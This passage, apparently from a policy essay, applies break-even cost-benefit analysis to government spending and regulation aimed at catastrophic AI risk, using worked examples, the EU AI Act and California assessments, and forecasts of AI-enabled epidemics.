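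Passing the test also doesn't show that a budget is the right size. One per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year. Suppose the first $10 billion a year would remove 15% of a 1% risk, because it would pay for the best researchers and the most obvious precautions, and the other $290 billion would remove a further 5%. The whole programme would pass, since 20% is more than the required 18%. But the extra $290 billion would need to remove about 17% to pass on its own, so most of the money would be wasted. The government should apply the test to each increase in spending as well as to the total.

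Another objection is that the probability of catastrophe is largely guesswork. Jones replies that people don't have to believe the probability is 90% before they act, because even 1% justifies economically large measures (quoted in Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). This is a good reply to anyone who demands proof of danger first. It is less persuasive to someone who puts the risk at 0.1% or lower, because then even spending 1% of GDP is too much. They could still support a smaller programme. Spending 0.01% of GDP, about $3 billion a year, would break even if it removed 1.8% of a 0.1% risk.

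The value of a statistical life may also be misleading for risks this large. It comes from choices about small risks, such as whether to buy a safer car. Someone who pays $500 to avoid a 1 in 20,000 chance of death can't necessarily pay $1 million to avoid a 10% chance. The problem is less serious for a 1% risk over two decades, because the payment comes to $5,000 a year, which is a lot of money but most Americans could afford it. Leaving out future generations, by contrast, lowers the estimate, because extinction would also prevent all later lives.

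In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley think governments should leave lives in the distant future out when they set policy on catastrophes. A government that gave those lives enormous weight would have to reduce extinction risk even at extreme cost to people alive today, which they argue a democratic government can't do. They also consider giving those lives such weight unnecessary, because standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

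Jones supports his estimate with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States spent about 4% of GDP, through lost economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. By the same arithmetic as before, this spending would break even by removing 12% of the risk. The comparison shows that a rich country can bear such costs, but not that they were worth bearing. Governments also had better evidence during the pandemic than they have for AI safety measures, because they could see within weeks whether infections were falling and change course.

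Since writing the paper, Jones has gone on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, as Platypus Economics discloses. Readers can check the arithmetic without trusting his motives, but they have more reason to be careful about the estimates of the probability of catastrophe and the effectiveness of the spending, which no AI company can judge impartially.

### Waiting, preparing and acting

Jones's calculation treats the spending as a single decision. The real-options approach that Gibson and Tang prefer also counts the benefit a government can expect from being able to revise that decision.

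The approach doesn't always favour acting early. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that assistants like the one in the invented example are dangerous, in which case a rule requiring safeguards would prevent $300 million of harm a year. Otherwise it would prevent nothing. The rule costs $90 million a year, and the regulator will learn after one year whether the assistants are dangerous. Over five years, ignoring discounting, its choices have these expected values:

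| Choice | Expected net benefit over five years |
|---|---|
| Impose the rule now and keep it | −$150 million |
| Impose it now, repeal it after a year if it proves unnecessary | $138 million |
| Wait a year, then impose it if the assistants are dangerous | $168 million |
| Wait a year, then need two more years to prepare the rule | $84 million |

Waiting is best here because the rule would cost $90 million in the first year and prevent only $60 million of expected harm. If the chance of danger were above 30%, the regulator should act at once. This 30% is another break-even value, but for the probability that the danger exists rather than the effectiveness of the remedy.

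The last row shows the value of preparation. If the regulator has no inspectors or test methods when the evidence arrives, it loses two years of protection, worth $84 million on average, so it would be worth spending up to that much now to be ready. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues make a similar argument about slowing down automated AI research. They are unsure that a slowdown would do more good than harm, but they expect their preferred version to be impossible without preparation. One of their criteria is that a policy should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks prove unlikely.

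The calculation changes if the harm is irreversible. A regulator that waits a year for evidence loses $60 million of expected benefit in the example, but it might lose everything if the danger were extinction. Gibson and Tang's preference for caution is strongest here, because a mistake could not be corrected. A precautionary rule still needs a way to decide which possible disasters deserve attention, though, because people can imagine almost any technology causing a catastrophe. The break-even probability is one way to do this. If a rule would be justified only if the chance of disaster were at least 50%, and nobody thinks the chance is above 1%, caution is a weak argument for it.

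Waiting, like a trial of unproven safeguards, is worthwhile only if evidence arrives in the meantime. The second row assumes that the regulator can repeal a rule as soon as it proves unnecessary, but politics can delay repeal because companies that have already paid to comply may want their competitors to keep paying as well.

### What official assessments counted

Governments have assessed several AI rules, mostly by estimating the costs in money and only describing the benefits. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that a supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to make an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, meet the requirements. Checking compliance could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission described the main benefits, better protection of safety and fundamental rights, in words.

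A break-even calculation would have been more informative. The rules break even if they prevent between €9,000 and €14,500 of harm per system. If being wrongly refused a job or a loan costs a person €5,000, that means preventing two or three such mistakes over the system's lifetime. This seems easy to achieve for software that screens thousands of applicants, but it may not be for a system that only a few people ever use.

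The assessment has little bearing on frontier AI because legislators added the Act's rules for general-purpose models after the Commission's 2021 proposal. The original comparison of costs and benefits therefore did not cover the rules most relevant to catastrophic risk.

California's privacy agency estimated the dollar value of some benefits in its 2024 assessment of a package of rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. It estimated that the rules would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. It put the benefits from lower cybercrime losses at $1.5 billion in 2027, rising to about $66 billion in 2036. The agency described other effects, such as more transparency about automated decisions and less discrimination, but did not estimate their dollar value.

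The total is therefore very little help in judging the rules on automated decisions, because almost all of the priced benefit comes from the cybersecurity measures. An opponent could have proposed keeping those measures and dropping the rest, which would have raised the benefit-cost ratio. The estimated benefit also grows more than fortyfold in nine years, so it must depend heavily on assumptions about future cybercrime. The agency's analysis would have been clearer with a separate break-even value for each part of the package.

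| Assessment | Priced | Described in words | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2021 | Compliance and checking costs | Protection of safety and rights | Later rules for general-purpose models |
| California, 2024 | Compliance costs, lower cybercrime losses | Transparency, less discrimination | Break-even values for each part |

### Whether cost-benefit analysis would block frontier AI rules

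If standard cost-benefit analysis is as unsuitable for AI as Gibson and Tang believe, it could stop governments from regulating frontier AI at all. The EU's AI Act is some evidence against this, since it became law without a monetary estimate of its main benefits. But a legislature can ignore an unfavourable calculation more easily than an agency can, so it is still useful to consider what a calculation for a frontier AI rule might look like.

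Suppose a rule makes five companies buy safeguards at $90 million a year each, for a total of $450 million. At $10 million per life, it has to prevent 45 deaths a year. In the influenza scenario from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, a set of three safeguards lowered the median forecast of a major epidemic by 0.85 percentage points. The value of that reduction depends on how many people an epidemic would kill and which of them count:

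| Deaths per epidemic | Whose lives count | Value of the full reduction | Share the rule must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Everyone's | $8.5 billion a year | 5% |
| 100,000 | Americans' only | About $360 million a year | More than 100% |
| 1 million | Americans' only | About $3.6 billion a year | About 13% |

These figures assume that deaths are spread evenly across the world's population, of which Americans make up about 4%. If the analyst counts everyone, the rule passes by a wide margin. If only Americans count and an epidemic kills 100,000 people, the rule fails even with full credit for all three safeguards, including DNA order screening. Whose lives to count is a moral and legal decision, and here it affects the result more than any evidence about the safeguards.

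The forecasts add at least as much uncertainty. A quarter of those in the Institute's later survey were for an annual risk of 0.005% or less. At 0.005%, eliminating the risk entirely would be worth only $50 million a year, so the rule would need some other benefit, such as preventing cyberattacks, to justify its cost.

The analysis would reliably block the rule only if the appraiser left the benefit out. Break-even analysis prevents this by requiring the appraiser to ask how large the benefit must be to justify the rule's costs. An official who thinks the rule would save fewer than 45 lives a year then has to defend that view.

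Cheap rules are much easier to justify. If a requirement to report serious incidents cost the industry $5 million a year, it would break even by preventing one death every two years. Nobody can measure whether it would prevent that many, but an official could reasonably believe it would on much weaker evidence than the $450 million rule would need.

A long pause in AI development would be the hardest measure to appraise, because it would also delay the technology's benefits. Even if an appraiser knew exactly how much a pause would reduce the risk, whether it was worthwhile would still depend on how people value those benefits. In earlier work, Jones found that the risk worth accepting for fast growth depends greatly on how much people value extra consumption. Under one common assumption, they would accept a 33% chance of extinction in exchange for 10% annual growth. If the value of extra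 consumption falls more quickly as people get richer, they would accept a chance of 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even these more cautious people might accept about 25%.
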